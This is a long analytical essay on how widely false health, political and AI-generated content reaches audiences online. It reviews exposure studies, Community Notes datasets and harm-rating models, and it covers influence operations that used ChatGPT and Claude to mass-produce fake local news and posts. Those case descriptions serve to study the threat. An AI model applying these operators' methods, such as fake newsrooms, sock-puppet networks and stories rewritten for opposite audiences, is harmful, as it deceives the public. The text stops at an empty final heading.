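In *Exposure to low-credibility online health content is limited*, Lyons, King and colleagues (2026) studied 1,059 US adults' use of websites and YouTube. According to MedBound Times' *Online Exposure to Medical Misinformation Concentrated Among Older Adults*, 13% of them visited a low-credibility health site within four weeks, and those visits made up 3% of all health browsing. The top 10% of participants made more than three quarters of the visits. This figure isn't comparable with the Twitter figure for politics, which looks more lopsided, because it counts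 websites that people chose to open rather than posts that might have appeared in a feed.

This concentration could raise or lower the harm per exposure. Someone who sees hundreds of false stories may already believe them, so one more changes little, or may be the person most likely to act on them.

### Vaccine headlines on Facebook

VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation* describes two experiments that Allen, Watts and Rand used to estimate the harm from COVID-19 vaccine headlines. In the first, 8,603 Americans each saw either a neutral post or one of 40 vaccine claims that fact-checkers had debunked, and said before and after how willing they were to be vaccinated. Seeing one false claim lowered willingness by 1.5 percentage points on average, though the effect varied a lot between claims.

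In the second experiment, 10,122 people did the same with 90 vaccine articles widely shared on Facebook. Other participants rated the headlines on how surprising, plausible and familiar they were, which party they favoured, and whether they suggested the vaccine was harmful to health. Only the last rating consistently predicted a headline's effect. False headlines lowered vaccination intentions more than true ones, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for how harmful the headline made the vaccine seem. Whether the headline came from a mainstream or a low-quality site made no significant difference.

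The researchers then predicted the effect of all 13,206 vaccine links that people publicly shared more than 100 times on Facebook in the first three months of 2021. These links had 2.7 billion views. Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation received 8.7 million of those views, or 0.3%.

Facebook had about 233 million US users, so flagged links had

8.7 million ÷ 233 million ≈ 0.037 views per user,

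or one view for every 27 users. If each view lowered vaccination intentions by 1.5 points, the average effect across all users was

0.037 × 1.5 ≈ 0.056 points.

This is close to the researchers' own estimate of 0.05 points, which they reached by predicting each link's effect separately. They estimated that unflagged stories that made the vaccine look harmful had an effect of 2.28 points, 46 times as large, according to CIDRAP's *Study*, a news report from an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota.

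The unflagged stories did 46 times as much damage overall as the flagged ones, even though a view of an unflagged story did less damage than a view of a flagged one. The unflagged stories must therefore have had more than 46 times as many views, or over 400 million.

| | Flagged as misinformation | Unflagged but sceptical |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Views | 8.7 million | over 400 million (inferred) |
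| Views per US user | 0.04 | over 1.7 (inferred) |
| Fall in intentions per view | about 1.5 points | less than for flagged links |
| Fall in intentions per US user | 0.05 points | 2.28 points |

One *Chicago Tribune* story about a doctor who died two weeks after being vaccinated had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links together. If its headline lowered intentions to get vaccinated by a quarter of a point per view, its total effect was about as large as that of all the flagged links. The story was true, and its text described the cause of death as uncertain, but most people who saw the headline probably never opened the article.

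The flagged links did more harm per view, but far fewer people saw them, so they accounted for only about 2% of the estimated damage. A count of false items would have missed nearly all the rest. Adding a spread weight for health wouldn't have helped, because every link in the study was about the same topic. The weight would have been the same for a little-seen claim about microchips in vaccines and the *Tribune* story. To tell them apart, an evaluator would need to know what each headline implied and how large an audience its publisher had.

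The 46-fold figure may overestimate the gap, however. The data covered only links, leaving out photos, videos and plain text. González-Bailón and colleagues found that users started most of the misinformation cascades on Facebook, and most posts by users contain no link, so the data could have missed a great deal of false vaccine content. Facebook also demoted flagged links, so their low reach partly reflects moderation, and a false story that nobody had checked might have spread further.

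The absolute size of the effect is less certain than the ratio. Participants reported their intentions straight after seeing a headline, and some would have changed their minds again. The total also counts each repeat view as much as a first view. The study's best-known figure is that about 3 million Americans went unvaccinated because of this content, which Allen calls a "back-of-the-envelope" estimate in Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024). A 2.3-point fall in vaccination intentions among 233 million users is about 5.4 million people, so the figure implies that a little over half of them went unvaccinated.

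### Health and politics on six platforms in Europe

A newer project compares topics directly. Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation, leads a group that measures false content on six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. The group published its first results in *Measuring the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2025). The follow-up, *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026), covers October 2025.

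The researchers searched each platform for around 100 keywords per language on health, the war in Ukraine, national politics, migration and climate change, and found about 3.3 million posts with 18 billion views. From these they sampled 500 posts per platform and country in proportion to views, so a video with a million views was 100 times as likely to be picked as one with 10,000. Fact-checkers then judged each post. The table's first column gives misinformation as a share of the posts they labelled false, credible or unverifiable. The second adds abusive posts and "borderline" ones, which support a misleading narrative without making a clearly false claim.

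| Platform | Misinformation | Including borderline and abusive posts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TikTok | 25.0% | 43.2% |
| Facebook | 14.9% | 33.6% |
| YouTube | 12.3% | 27.0% |
| X | 10.6% | 31.8% |
| Instagram | 7.7% | 16.2% |
| LinkedIn | 1.0% | 4.1% |

Health accounted for 42.8% of the misinformation posts, the war in Ukraine for about 23%, national politics for 12%, migration for 7.7% and climate change for 6.4%. The first round, in spring 2025, gave broadly similar results. But much of the content about the war and migration is also political. One common claim was that foreign powers control Ukraine, and another was that immigration is a plot to replace native populations. Together, the war, migration and national politics made up about 43% of the posts, the same as health.

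Health made up about 80% of the misinformation on Instagram, the highest share of any platform, compared with about half on TikTok and Facebook. But multiplying each platform's overall misinformation rate by its health share suggests that people are more likely to see false health claims on TikTok, where they made up about 12% of the posts, than on Facebook (7%) or Instagram (6%). Migration made up a larger share of misinformation on X than on any other platform, at 16%.

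These shares depend on the search terms. Half of the keywords were neutral, such as "Covid-19", and half were ambiguous or typical of false claims, such as "climate scam". A broader set of health terms would have raised health's share, and topics without keywords, such as finance, could appear only by accident. The shares also don't give the proportion of health posts that were false. The most common false narrative overall was that diet or folk remedies can treat major diseases, with claims ranging from lemon detoxifying the body to essential oils curing cancer. Posts making these two claims count equally as health posts, although the claims differ greatly in potential harm.

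### Is exposure too low to matter?

A figure of 25% for TikTok seems hard to reconcile with a 2024 research review by Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, which concluded that average exposure to misinformation is low. Budak and colleagues object to large numbers given without a denominator. News reports emphasized that a misleadingly edited video of Joe Biden had 17 million views across social media. By comparison, the 20 most viewed Facebook posts in the US in early 2023 had 776 million views, and even those were only 0.04% of what Americans saw on the platform that quarter. They also cite research showing that untrustworthy sites received 5.9% of Americans' visits to news sites around the 2016 election, and that fewer than 1% of Americans consumed 85% of vaccine-sceptical content between 2016 and 2019.

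They add that studies of sharing tend to make the problem look bigger. In one dataset, fake news sites received 7.0% of clicks on links publicly shared at least 100 times, but only 2.5% of clicks in representative data. Another Science Feedback measure needs the same caution. On X, accounts that repeatedly posted misinformation got about 10 times as many likes, comments and shares per post as credible accounts with similar followings, up from about 4 times in the first round, but this doesn't mean that 10 times as many people saw their posts.

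Budak and colleagues want platforms to focus on the small groups who see most misinformation, and they think people's own choices explain more of that exposure than algorithms do. *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026), an audit of TikTok's search function, illustrates how much a user's choices can matter. In searches about possible breast cancer symptoms, 54.1% of relevant results contained possible misinformation when the query was about alternative medicine, compared with 6.3% when it asked for medical information. A low average can therefore hide much higher exposure among patients who search for alternative medicine.

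In the main reply to the low-exposure argument, *Why Misinformation Must Not Be Ignored*, Ecker, Tay and colleagues (2024) argue that misinformation is common enough to matter under a reasonably inclusive definition, and that it affects important beliefs and behaviour. The vaccine data support the first point. Of the 2.7 billion views, 0.3% went to flagged links and 5.1% to low-credibility sites, but if the estimate of over 400 million views is right, about 15% or more went to unflagged stories that made the vaccine look harmful. Whether exposure was negligible depends largely on which of these counts as misinformation. Science Feedback's rate for X similarly triples when borderline and abusive posts are included.

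Much of the remaining disagreement comes from using different denominators. Science Feedback removed entertainment, sport and other off-topic posts before calculating its rates, so 25% of posts on the chosen topics could be a small fraction of everything people watch on TikTok. Budak and colleagues' smallest percentages are shares of everything people saw. Both figures can be accurate, but the second is a poor guide to what someone looking for health advice will see.

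The dispute about causes is harder to resolve. Altay and Mercier (2026), in *Misinformation is a symptom*, agree that false claims shape the form mistaken beliefs take, such as the belief that vaccines cause autism, but doubt that they cause people to refuse vaccines. They see demand for such content as a sign of deeper problems like mistrust and polarisation. Tay, van der Linden and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation is both a symptom and a cause*, reply that the influence runs in both directions. Allen, Watts and Rand's experiments suggest that headlines have some effect of their own, since random assignment rules out prior mistrust as the explanation. However, the experiments measured people's intentions, not whether they got vaccinated.

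### Total views and reach per item

Health ranks first in the European data, whereas politics ranked first in the Twitter cascades. Both rankings can be right, because the European figures measure a topic's total views and the Twitter figures measure how far each item spread. In the harm formula, total views are n × r, while the spread of each item is closer to r alone. Suppose people post 1,000 false health items that get 500 views each, and 100 false political items that get 2,000 views each. The health items get 500,000 views in total and the political items get 200,000, even though each political item gets more views. A spread weight should use r, because a test of a language model already gives the number of items.

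Science Feedback's sample could give a rough estimate of r. A post's chance of entering the sample was proportional to its views, so posts with few views are underrepresented. Averaging 1/views over the sampled false posts on a topic, then taking the inverse, corrects for this and estimates the mean number of views per post. A few posts with very low view counts could distort the estimate, and it would cover only posts that the keyword searches found.

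Any such estimate could also go out of date quickly or not hold in other countries. TikTok's misinformation rate rose from about 20% to 25% between the two rounds, about six months apart. Most of the other exposure data come from the United States. Budak and colleagues warn that evidence is scarce outside the US and Western Europe, where weaker moderation in other languages may make the harm worse.

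View counts also don't show what viewers believe. Guess and colleagues asked some of their respondents about vaccines before tracking their browsing. Among the third with the least favourable attitudes, 0.77% visited a vaccine-sceptical page, compared with 0.89% of the third with the most favourable attitudes. The gap was much larger for other pages about vaccines, which 19% of the most favourable third visited, compared with 8% of the least favourable.

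## How AI-generated falsehoods spread on social media

Most of the reach figures so far describe posts that people made, or that researchers did not sort by origin. Someone testing a language model needs figures for AI-generated posts. The older figures can stand in for them only under one condition. Let r_d be the average number of views of a human-made false post on topic d, and let a_d be the factor by which AI origin changes that number. For AI-generated posts, the ratio between politics and finance is then

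(a_politics × r_politics) / (a_finance × r_finance)

If AI origin multiplies views by the same factor for political and financial posts, that factor cancels out when the two topics are compared. Weights based on how far human-made posts spread on each topic then also fit AI-generated posts, even if AI-generated posts get far more views on every topic. If AI origin increases the spread of political posts more than that of financial ones, those weights are wrong for AI-generated posts. Whether the effect of AI origin varies by topic therefore matters more than whether AI-generated falsehoods spread further in general.

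### Misleading posts on X

*Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) is the largest direct comparison. It covers 82,076 posts from January 2023 to January 2025 that had at least one Community Note that raters had found helpful. The researchers used a language model to label the posts from their notes, which often explain that a picture or video is fake, rather than from the posts themselves. A post was labelled AI-generated if at least one helpful note referred to AI-generated content, which was true of 6,024 posts (7.33%). To check the labels, three people looked at 100 pairs of posts and picked the post in each pair that seemed more likely to be AI-generated. Their choices matched the labels 92% of the time.

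| Topic | Share of AI-generated posts | Share of other misleading posts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Politics | 38.78% | 46.94% |
| Entertainment | 18.73% | 9.89% |
| Health | 3.80% | 11.22% |

The shares of all other topics differ by 3 points or less. These figures concern n in the harm formula, the number of items in circulation, and don't show how far each item spreads. The low figure for health may also be partly an artefact. Only 12.63% of the AI-generated posts had no picture or video, compared with 30.16% of the others. A false claim about a vaccine often needs no picture, and if a language model wrote it, the person writing the note would usually have no way of knowing, so the post would count as human-made.

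AI-generated posts averaged about 2.8 million views, 40.19% more than the others, which averaged about 2.0 million. They also had 47.82% more likes, but only 16.90% more reposts. Drolsbach and colleagues used a regression to account for each post's topic, tone, believability, harmfulness and type of media, and for the author's followers, account age and verified status. After this adjustment, AI-generated posts had 12.28% more views, 19.25% more likes and 15.91% more reposts.

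AI-generated posts came from accounts with fewer followers on average (about 596,000 compared with 882,000), which should have reduced their views. Other differences, including topic, must therefore have raised them. A rough calculation from the published coefficients suggests that the different mix of topics alone would give AI-generated posts about 12 to 13% more views, as much as the whole adjusted gap. An evaluator who already weights by topic should therefore use the adjusted gap, because the raw gap would count the topic difference twice. The adjusted figure isn't very stable, however. It falls to about 10% if the analysis includes only posts that the language model labeled with high confidence, and rises to about 20% if the regression also accounts for whether note writers had marked the post as manipulated media.

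### Reposts and views rank topics differently

The regression also gives estimates for each topic. The table converts coefficients from the paper's supplement into percentage differences from posts in the "other" category, holding the other variables in the regression constant. A dash means the difference was not statistically significant.

| Topic | Reposts | Likes | Views |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
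| Politics | +12% | −34% | −56% |
| Health | – | −44% | −45% |
| Entertainment | – | +32% | +15% |
| Business | −26% | −43% | – |
| Crime | +20% | +19% | – |
| Technology | −18% | −27% | −28% |
| Sports | −38% | −20% | −40% |

Political posts got more reposts than posts on most other topics, as in the older Twitter cascades, but they got the fewest views of any topic. They had about 50% more reposts than business posts but less than half as many views. Weighting by reposts would therefore count a false political story as 1.5 times a false business story, while weighting by views would count it as about 0.44 times. The weight based on views is closer to the right input for the harm formula.

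There are also reasons not to adopt 0.44. The estimates control for harmfulness and tone, but a spread weight should include any extra reach that political posts get from being angrier. Some of the business posts may also have been paid advertisements, which get views through payment rather than reposts. Still, the reversal shows that topics may rank differently by views than by reposts, even before considering AI.

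Evidence on whether harmful posts spread more widely is also mixed. Posts that a language model rated highly harmful got about 48% more reposts than those it rated low, but slightly fewer views. In the earlier Birdwatch study, where users rated harm, harmful posts got fewer reposts. So whether lower reach offsets the greater harm of each exposure seems to depend on who judges the harm and how researchers measure reach.

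None of this settles whether topic differences are the same for AI-generated posts. The regression has the form

log(expected views) = … + β₁ × AI + β₅ × topic + …

with no term for AI and topic combined. It therefore assumes that AI origin multiplies views by the same factor, e^0.116 or about 1.12, on every topic. If AI origin doubled the views of celebrity stories and halved those of health stories, the model would report a single figure somewhere in between. In other words, the published analysis assumes the condition that would let the older spread weights carry over, and doesn't test it. Adding the missing term would be simple. The topic shares imply about 2,300 AI-generated posts on politics and 1,100 on entertainment, which is probably enough for a useful estimate, but only about 230 on health.

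### Likes and the most viral 1%

Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, built a larger dataset called CONVEX from the same system. It runs to January 2026 and pairs about 66,000 notes about images and 86,000 about videos with the posts they refer to. Unlike Drolsbach and colleagues, they included notes that never gained enough support to appear. They sorted the posts into three kinds: miscaptioned (real media with a misleading description), edited, and AI-generated. AI-generated posts made up 16.3% of the image set and 12.8% of the video set. Most of the rest were miscaptioned.

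They call a post viral if its reposts, likes and replies together put it in the top 1% for that month among posts of the same medium. The virality share of a category c in month m is then

V(c, m) = P(c | viral, m) / P(c | m)

or the category's share of viral posts divided by its share of all posts. Suppose a month has 2,000 image posts, of which 320 (16%) are AI-generated. Twenty posts are viral, and if 5 of those (25%) are AI-generated, V is 25 / 16, or about 1.56. With one fewer, V would be 1.25. CONVEX has roughly 2,000 image entries a month, so the figure for any single month is unreliable, and only the average over many months means much.

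| | Images | Videos |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI-generated | 1.56 | 1.25 |
| Edited | 1.02 | 1.13 |
| Miscaptioned | 0.91 | 0.97 |

Since viral posts are defined as the top 1% of all posts, these averages mean that about 16 in every 1,000 AI-generated images went viral, compared with 9 in every 1,000 miscaptioned ones. This is a modest advantage.

This measure excludes views, and likes contributed most to the AI-generated posts' success. To compare types of engagement, Chrysidis and colleagues put reposts, replies and likes on a common scale within each month, then added reposts and replies and subtracted twice the likes. AI-generated posts scored lower than miscaptioned ones, so they drew more likes relative to reposts and replies. Similarly, the raw gaps that Drolsbach and colleagues found were nearly three times as large for likes as for reposts. A repost shows a false story to more people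 directly, whereas a like does so only if the platform's ranking system responds to it. A score that counts likes, reposts and replies equally may therefore exaggerate how much further AI-generated images spread.

CONVEX compares kinds of manipulation and not topics, so it can't supply the missing term either.

### Which posts get a note

Both datasets contain only posts that somebody thought worth correcting. This can create a gap in reach where none exists. Suppose AI-generated and other false posts spread equally well, so that of every 1,000 posts of either kind, 900 get 10,000 views and 100 get 1 million. Users write notes on all the big posts. They also write notes on 10% of the small human-made ones but only 5% of the small AI-generated ones, perhaps because an obvious fake doesn't seem worth the trouble. The average views in the sample are then

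human-made: (90 × 10,000 + 100 × 1,000,000) / 190 ≈ 531,000

AI-generated: (45 × 10,000 + 100 × 1,000,000) / 145 ≈ 693,000

AI-generated posts appear to get 30% more views, a bigger gap than the adjusted one on X, although the two kinds spread identically.

The bias could also run the other way, and CONVEX has some evidence for each direction. AI-generated images attracted slightly fewer notes per post than miscaptioned ones, and their first note took a median of 11.7 hours to appear, compared with 9.4 for miscaptioned images, which suggests that people are slower to write notes on them. But once someone had written a note, raters agreed more readily. Among videos, 36% of AI-generated posts had a note on which raters reached agreement, compared with 30% of miscaptioned ones. A sample restricted to helpful notes, like that of Drolsbach and colleagues, will therefore overrepresent AI-generated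 posts relative to all posts with notes, and possibly include more small ones.

Comparisons between topics share this weakness, as they did in the fact-checked Twitter data. A political falsehood that divides raters along party lines may never get a note rated helpful, and if volunteers are more eager to flag posts from small political accounts than from small business accounts, false political posts will look less widely seen than they are. This might explain part of the 56% deficit in views. Chrysidis and colleagues cite earlier research in which only about 11.5% of proposed notes gained enough support to appear, so such effects could be large. They also had to leave out posts that had since disappeared, including any hoax that its author deleted after a correction.

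Drolsbach and colleagues relied entirely on the text of the notes to label posts as AI-generated. In CONVEX, a keyword search could find mentions of AI or a particular AI tool in only about 61% of the notes on AI-generated images and 53% of those on AI-generated videos. Drolsbach and colleagues used a language model that could also catch indirect wording, but some AI-generated posts probably ended up in the comparison group, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

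Software that inspects images directly still misses many AI-generated ones. Chrysidis and colleagues tested six systems on about 21,700 images from X, half of them AI-generated. The most accurate system was right 70% of the time, and all six caught a smaller share of AI-generated images as image generators improved. Google's Gemma 3, for example, caught 82% of those from early 2023 but 62% of those from late 2025. If the most realistic fakes spread differently from the obvious ones, a dataset of detected fakes won't show the difference.

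### Reddit and Instagram

Evidence from other platforms is thinner. Chauhan, Hong and Vazhaeparambil (2025), in *When GenAI Meets Fake News*, studied 5,660 posts with images from five Reddit communities, including ones for politics, conspiracy theories and deepfakes. They used classifiers to label whether each post was misinformation and whether each image was AI-generated. They then grouped posts that shared an image into 1,804 cascades.

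| | Average score per post (upvotes) | Average cascade size (posts) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misinformation with an AI-generated image | 22,991 | 27.0 |
| Misinformation without one | 35,567 | 2.6 |
| AI-generated image, no misinformation | 1,809 | 5.1 |
| Neither | 6,321 | 2.3 |

Chauhan and colleagues found that misinformation with an AI-generated image received fewer upvotes than misinformation without one, but its cascades were about ten times larger. They conclude that the combination produces exceptionally viral cascades, but their method of building cascades weakens this result. They counted visually similar posts by the same author as one cascade, so a person who kept posting variants of a picture would appear to have started a large one. The cascades that combined misinformation with AI-generated images lasted 577 days on average and almost never left the community where they began,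 which looks more like people reusing a picture than a story spreading from person to person.

The reported cascade depth adds no information beyond cascade size. Where Reddit recorded no link between two posts, the researchers assumed that the later post had copied the one immediately before it. Average depth is exactly one less than average size in all four groups, as it would be if every cascade were a single chain. The misinformation labels are also rough, matching human judgement about 80% of the time.

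*The Meme Is the Message* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analysed 239,526 Instagram images about the US presidential election from April to August 2024. AI-generated images didn't generally get more engagement than other images. Memes got more engagement, and AI-generated memes got an additional boost. The sample includes both true and false election images, but the results suggest that some of the advantage of AI-generated posts on X may come from their format. The regression by Drolsbach and colleagues accounts for whether a post has an image or video, but it counts both memes and news photographs as images.

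### Text written by language models

This evidence is mainly about pictures and video, while tests of language models mostly measure text. Of the 6,024 AI-generated posts that Drolsbach and colleagues found, only about 760 had no media attached, and the example they print of such a post links to media elsewhere. Readers can sometimes spot a flaw in an AI-generated picture, such as a six-fingered hand, but a paragraph from a language model rarely contains a comparable flaw for a note to point out.

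Researchers who look directly for machine-written text find little of it, though their tools are unreliable when it is so rare. In *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025) examined 24.7 million election posts from July to September 2024 and classified 12.33% of the images and 1.37% of the texts as AI-generated. Their text detector scored 0.96 out of 1 on a measure of accuracy, but half of the posts in the test set were AI-generated, whereas real posts are overwhelmingly human. If the detector wrongly flagged just 1% of human posts, about 244,000 of the roughly 339,000 texts it flagged, or more than 70%, would be false alarms.

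Sharing of AI-generated content was also concentrated, with about 3% of the users who shared AI-generated text accounting for 80% of it. The most influential sharers were more likely to pay for X Premium and to behave like automated accounts. As with human-made falsehoods, an item's reach may depend more on who posts it than on its topic.

Macko, Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Speculation*, looked specifically at disinformation. They ran two detectors on a multilingual collection of social media posts containing claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated, and counted a text as machine-written only if one detector was certain and the other did not firmly disagree. The share rose from 0.93% in 2021 to 1.85% in 2023. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the 2021 figure probably consists mostly of false alarms and machine translation. On social media posts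 of known origin, the method caught only 49.9% of the machine-written ones. Treating the 2021 figure as the false-alarm rate gives a corrected share for 2023 of

(1.85% − 0.93%) / (49.9% − 0.93%) ≈ 1.9%

or about one post in 50. The proportion varied by language, from under 2% overall to 4.7% in Polish and 4.2% in French. It was 1.5% on Instagram, 1.29% on Facebook and 0.64% on X, so the platform that supplies most of the data on reach had the lowest share of the three.

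Macko and colleagues measured how common such text is, not how far it spreads. The best evidence on spread comes from LinkedIn, but it isn't about misinformation. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (Wu, Ng and colleagues, 2026) scored 995,629 posts from June 2025 to February 2026 on a scale from 0 (no sign of AI) to 1. When posts by the same author were compared, to remove differences in audience size, each 0.1 increase in the AI score was associated with 1.5% more reactions and comments, or about 16% compounded over the whole scale.

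Nearly all of that came from features a human writer could copy. AI-assisted posts were longer and contained fewer links, and both are associated with more engagement on LinkedIn. Ten such features explained 92.4% of the association, and the remainder was indistinguishable from zero. If false text behaves the same way, AI authorship by itself has little effect on reach, and a would be close to 1 on every topic once posts are alike in length and format. But LinkedIn users mostly post about work under their own names, and the heaviest users of AI wrote about politics in only 1.6% of their posts, compared with 5.9% for the lightest users. Reactions and comments also don't measure how often a post was viewed.

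AI use was also associated with more posting. Authors whose AI scores rose during the period posted 10.7% more often in its second half, while those whose scores barely changed posted 5.7% less. But authors whose scores fell also posted 4.5% more, so AI can't be the whole explanation. More posting of disinformation would raise n even if r stayed the same.

Average reach per post may also be the wrong measure when posts are coordinated. *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026) argues that judging messages one at a time misses the links between them. Grimme grouped suspected AI-written posts about the 2024 US election by time, user and topic, and found growing amounts of such content and coordinated activity. Fifty posts with 200 views each have the same total reach as one post with 10,000, but they may make an opinion look more popular.

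### Rating by consequence

Fact-checkers have begun to sort AI-generated falsehoods by the harm they could cause instead of by topic or reach. Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (October 2026) reports that AI-generated false content now makes up nearly a quarter of what the British charity checks. Its report with the University of Westminster, *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, analyses 112 AI-generated or AI-altered items that circulated between January 2025 and March 2026. People in the UK saw these items tens of millions of times in total.

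The analysts judged 94 of the items to be substantively false or misleading and the other 18 only narrowly inaccurate. They found that 46 of the 112 had caused or contributed to specific harms, or had a substantive potential to do so, and that the remaining 66 had little or none. The harms fell into eight fields:

- serious unrest or vigilante violence
- abuse bad enough to affect people's health or behaviour
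- financial loss through scams
- damage to individual or public health
- people's engagement with the police and courts
- attitudes to climate policy
- susceptibility to harmful conspiracy theories
- wider social and political attitudes

The 46 dangerous items make up 41% of the sample, but that share can't be generalized to all AI-generated falsehoods. Full Fact describes the sample as a snapshot, not an exhaustive one, and fact-checkers presumably choose items that look important. Within the sample, counting all 112 items equally would give most of the weight to items that the analysts considered nearly harmless.

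*Fact-checking what matters* (Cunliffe-Jones, 2026) explains the model behind these ratings, which is based on a study of 250 false or misleading claims. The model has three tests, applied in order: whether the claim, if believed, would give people a substantially false understanding; whether enough people believe it to cause a particular harm if they act on it; and whether those people have the means and motivation to act. A report that gets the type of aircraft in a crash wrong does not meet the first test, because readers still understand what happened. The model makes exceptions for harms that don't require belief, such as when a false headline lures people into downloading a virus.

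These fields of harm differ from topics. A faked video of a politician recommending a bogus investment is about politics, but the harm is financial. Two items on the same topic can also get opposite ratings, and weighting by topic can't reflect that difference.

The difference from rating by reach lies in the second question, because the number of people who must act varies enormously. Thousands of Americans believed the 2016 "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory about a Washington restaurant, but it took only one of them to attack the place. A boycott that hurts a large company needs thousands of participants. The harm formula multiplies exposures by a constant average harm, and neither case fits that well. Suppose one viewer in a million would turn violent after seeing a claim. The chance that at least one does so after v views by different people is

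1 − (1 − 0.000001)^v

which is about 1% for 10,000 views, 63% for 1 million and 86% for 2 million. Doubling a large audience raises the risk by much less than double. For a boycott that needs 10,000 participants, with one viewer in 1,000 joining, 5 million views achieve almost nothing and 10 million may be enough. Small differences in reach thus matter a great deal near the threshold and hardly at all far from it.

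Rating false claims by consequence requires more judgement than counting them. *Trial finds predictive model helps fact-checkers identify false claims* describes a six-month trial in 2024. It was published by CAMRI, the Westminster research institute where Cunliffe-Jones developed the model. Three fact-checking organisations examined 100 false claims, using seven questions to choose which claims to check and a separate set of 14 to rate them afterwards. Independent researchers found that the process helped users focus on consequential claims but was difficult to apply consistently across people and organisations. Cunliffe-Jones wants researchers to compare the ratings with what later happened, which would show whether the ratings predict harm.

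The ratings would also be difficult to apply when testing a language model, because they draw on how audiences responded to a claim, and a test output has had no audience. When such evidence is lacking, Cunliffe-Jones suggests judging how believable a claim is from its plausibility, its ease of understanding, its emotional effect, its fit with stories people have already heard and the credibility of its source. An evaluator could judge most of these from the text, but the source depends on who eventually posts it.

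## How large an audience AI-assisted influence operations reach

The evidence so far mostly concerns single posts. Influence operations can produce thousands of posts and articles, and some recent ones used commercial language models. The model's developer can see what the operators asked for, and investigators can look for the results online. These cases therefore allow a rough comparison between volume and reach.

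In May 2024, OpenAI published its first report on AI-assisted influence operations. Operations in Russia, China, Iran and Israel had used AI to write comments, invent fake people and debug code (Michigan Public, 2024). Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, said at the time that AI could help an operation produce more content but didn't solve the problem of distributing it. Most later cases support this.

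### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, both grade operations on a scale that Nimmo proposed in *The Breakout Scale* (2020), before he joined OpenAI. The scale is meant for researchers who have just found an operation and don't know its goal. They look only at what outsiders can observe, such as which platforms and communities the content has reached and who has repeated it.

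| Category | How far the operation has spread |
| --- | --- |
| One | One community on one platform |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms |
| Four | Mainstream media repeat its content |
| Five | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it |
| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or it calls for violence |

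The scale doesn't count viewers, so its category number can't stand in for r, the number of exposures per item, in the harm formula. A post that a million people see within one community on one platform is in Category One, while an article that 200 people read on a newspaper's website can be in Category Four. A call for violence qualifies for Category Six even if few people see it.

### Large output, small audience

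The operation with the biggest gap between output and audience was run by LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) traces an account to the agency that used Claude to write and rewrite political news for about 70 websites posing as independent local newsrooms. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. About 70 matching accounts on X promoted the articles, and more than 250 other fake accounts commented on them. The network had no consistent politics and sometimes rewrote the same story in opposite directions for different readers, which suggests that it worked for paying clients. Most of what it published drew little visible response from real people. Anthropic found no sign that the articles had spread beyond the network's own sites and accounts, and rated the operation Category Two.

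Anthropic gave the same rating to a commercial platform that targeted Malaysian voters and controlled about 1,000 fake accounts on X. The operators' dashboard showed figures in the millions for one senior official's account, and one request was for a million artificial views for the prime minister's. Anthropic couldn't verify the figures. If they are even partly accurate, some of the views that social media platforms report come from the operations themselves, and an evaluator who estimates r from public view counts would count automated views as human ones.

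Chinese campaigns have had similarly small audiences. OpenAI's *Operation “Nine–emdash Line”* (2025) describes bulk posts about the South China Sea and Hong Kong activists. Often only the operators' own accounts replied to or reposted them, and OpenAI rated the campaign Category Two. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two later campaigns, one blaming data centres for rising electricity bills and the other attacking US tariffs. OpenAI rated both only Category One. Most of the posts got little or no response, even though many Americans already cared about electricity prices.

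OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a much larger Chinese programme. A user asked ChatGPT to polish status reports, which suggest that the programme had at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. One of its campaigns targeted Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused to help plan that campaign, which apparently went ahead anyway. The YouTube videos that investigators found had fewer than ten views each, and the most viewed image they found on Pixiv, an art-sharing site, had 108. The user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days, so investigators probably saw only part of the campaign.

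The best view counts come from a Russian operation that published pro-Russian news aimed at Africa and Britain. According to OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025), its main X account had 172 followers, and none of its posts had more than four reposts. Its videos did better, with one YouTube channel getting about 255,000 views across 50 videos, an average of 5,100 each. On TikTok, the most viewed of 56 videos had 63,300 views and the least viewed had 87. These counts aren't negligible, but OpenAI found no sign that anyone had reshared the videos or that news outlets had cited them, and it rated the operation Category Two.

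### One prompt, six accounts

In most of these cases, the text, the topic and the accounts all differ, so it is hard to say which determined the size of the audience. One Russian case comes closer to an experiment. A user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network on Telegram and X, asked ChatGPT for seven posts in a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account.

| | Followers of the account | Views of the post |
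| --- | --- | --- |
| Most viewed | over 600,000 | over 150,000 |
| Least viewed | 827 | 57 |

The larger account had about 725 times as many followers, and its post got more than 2,600 times as many views. The same model wrote both posts for the same person at the same time, so OpenAI concludes that follower counts probably explain the difference better than AI authorship does. The older Twitter data fit this conclusion, since follower count was more strongly associated with reposts than falsehood was. But six posts are a very small sample, and the wording may also have mattered. OpenAI counted the followers in January 2026, and the numbers may have been different when the posts appeared.

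Rybar's main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, and OpenAI rated the operation at the top end of Category Three. OpenAI didn't rate it higher because no mainstream outlet repeated the content.

### Audiences that already existed

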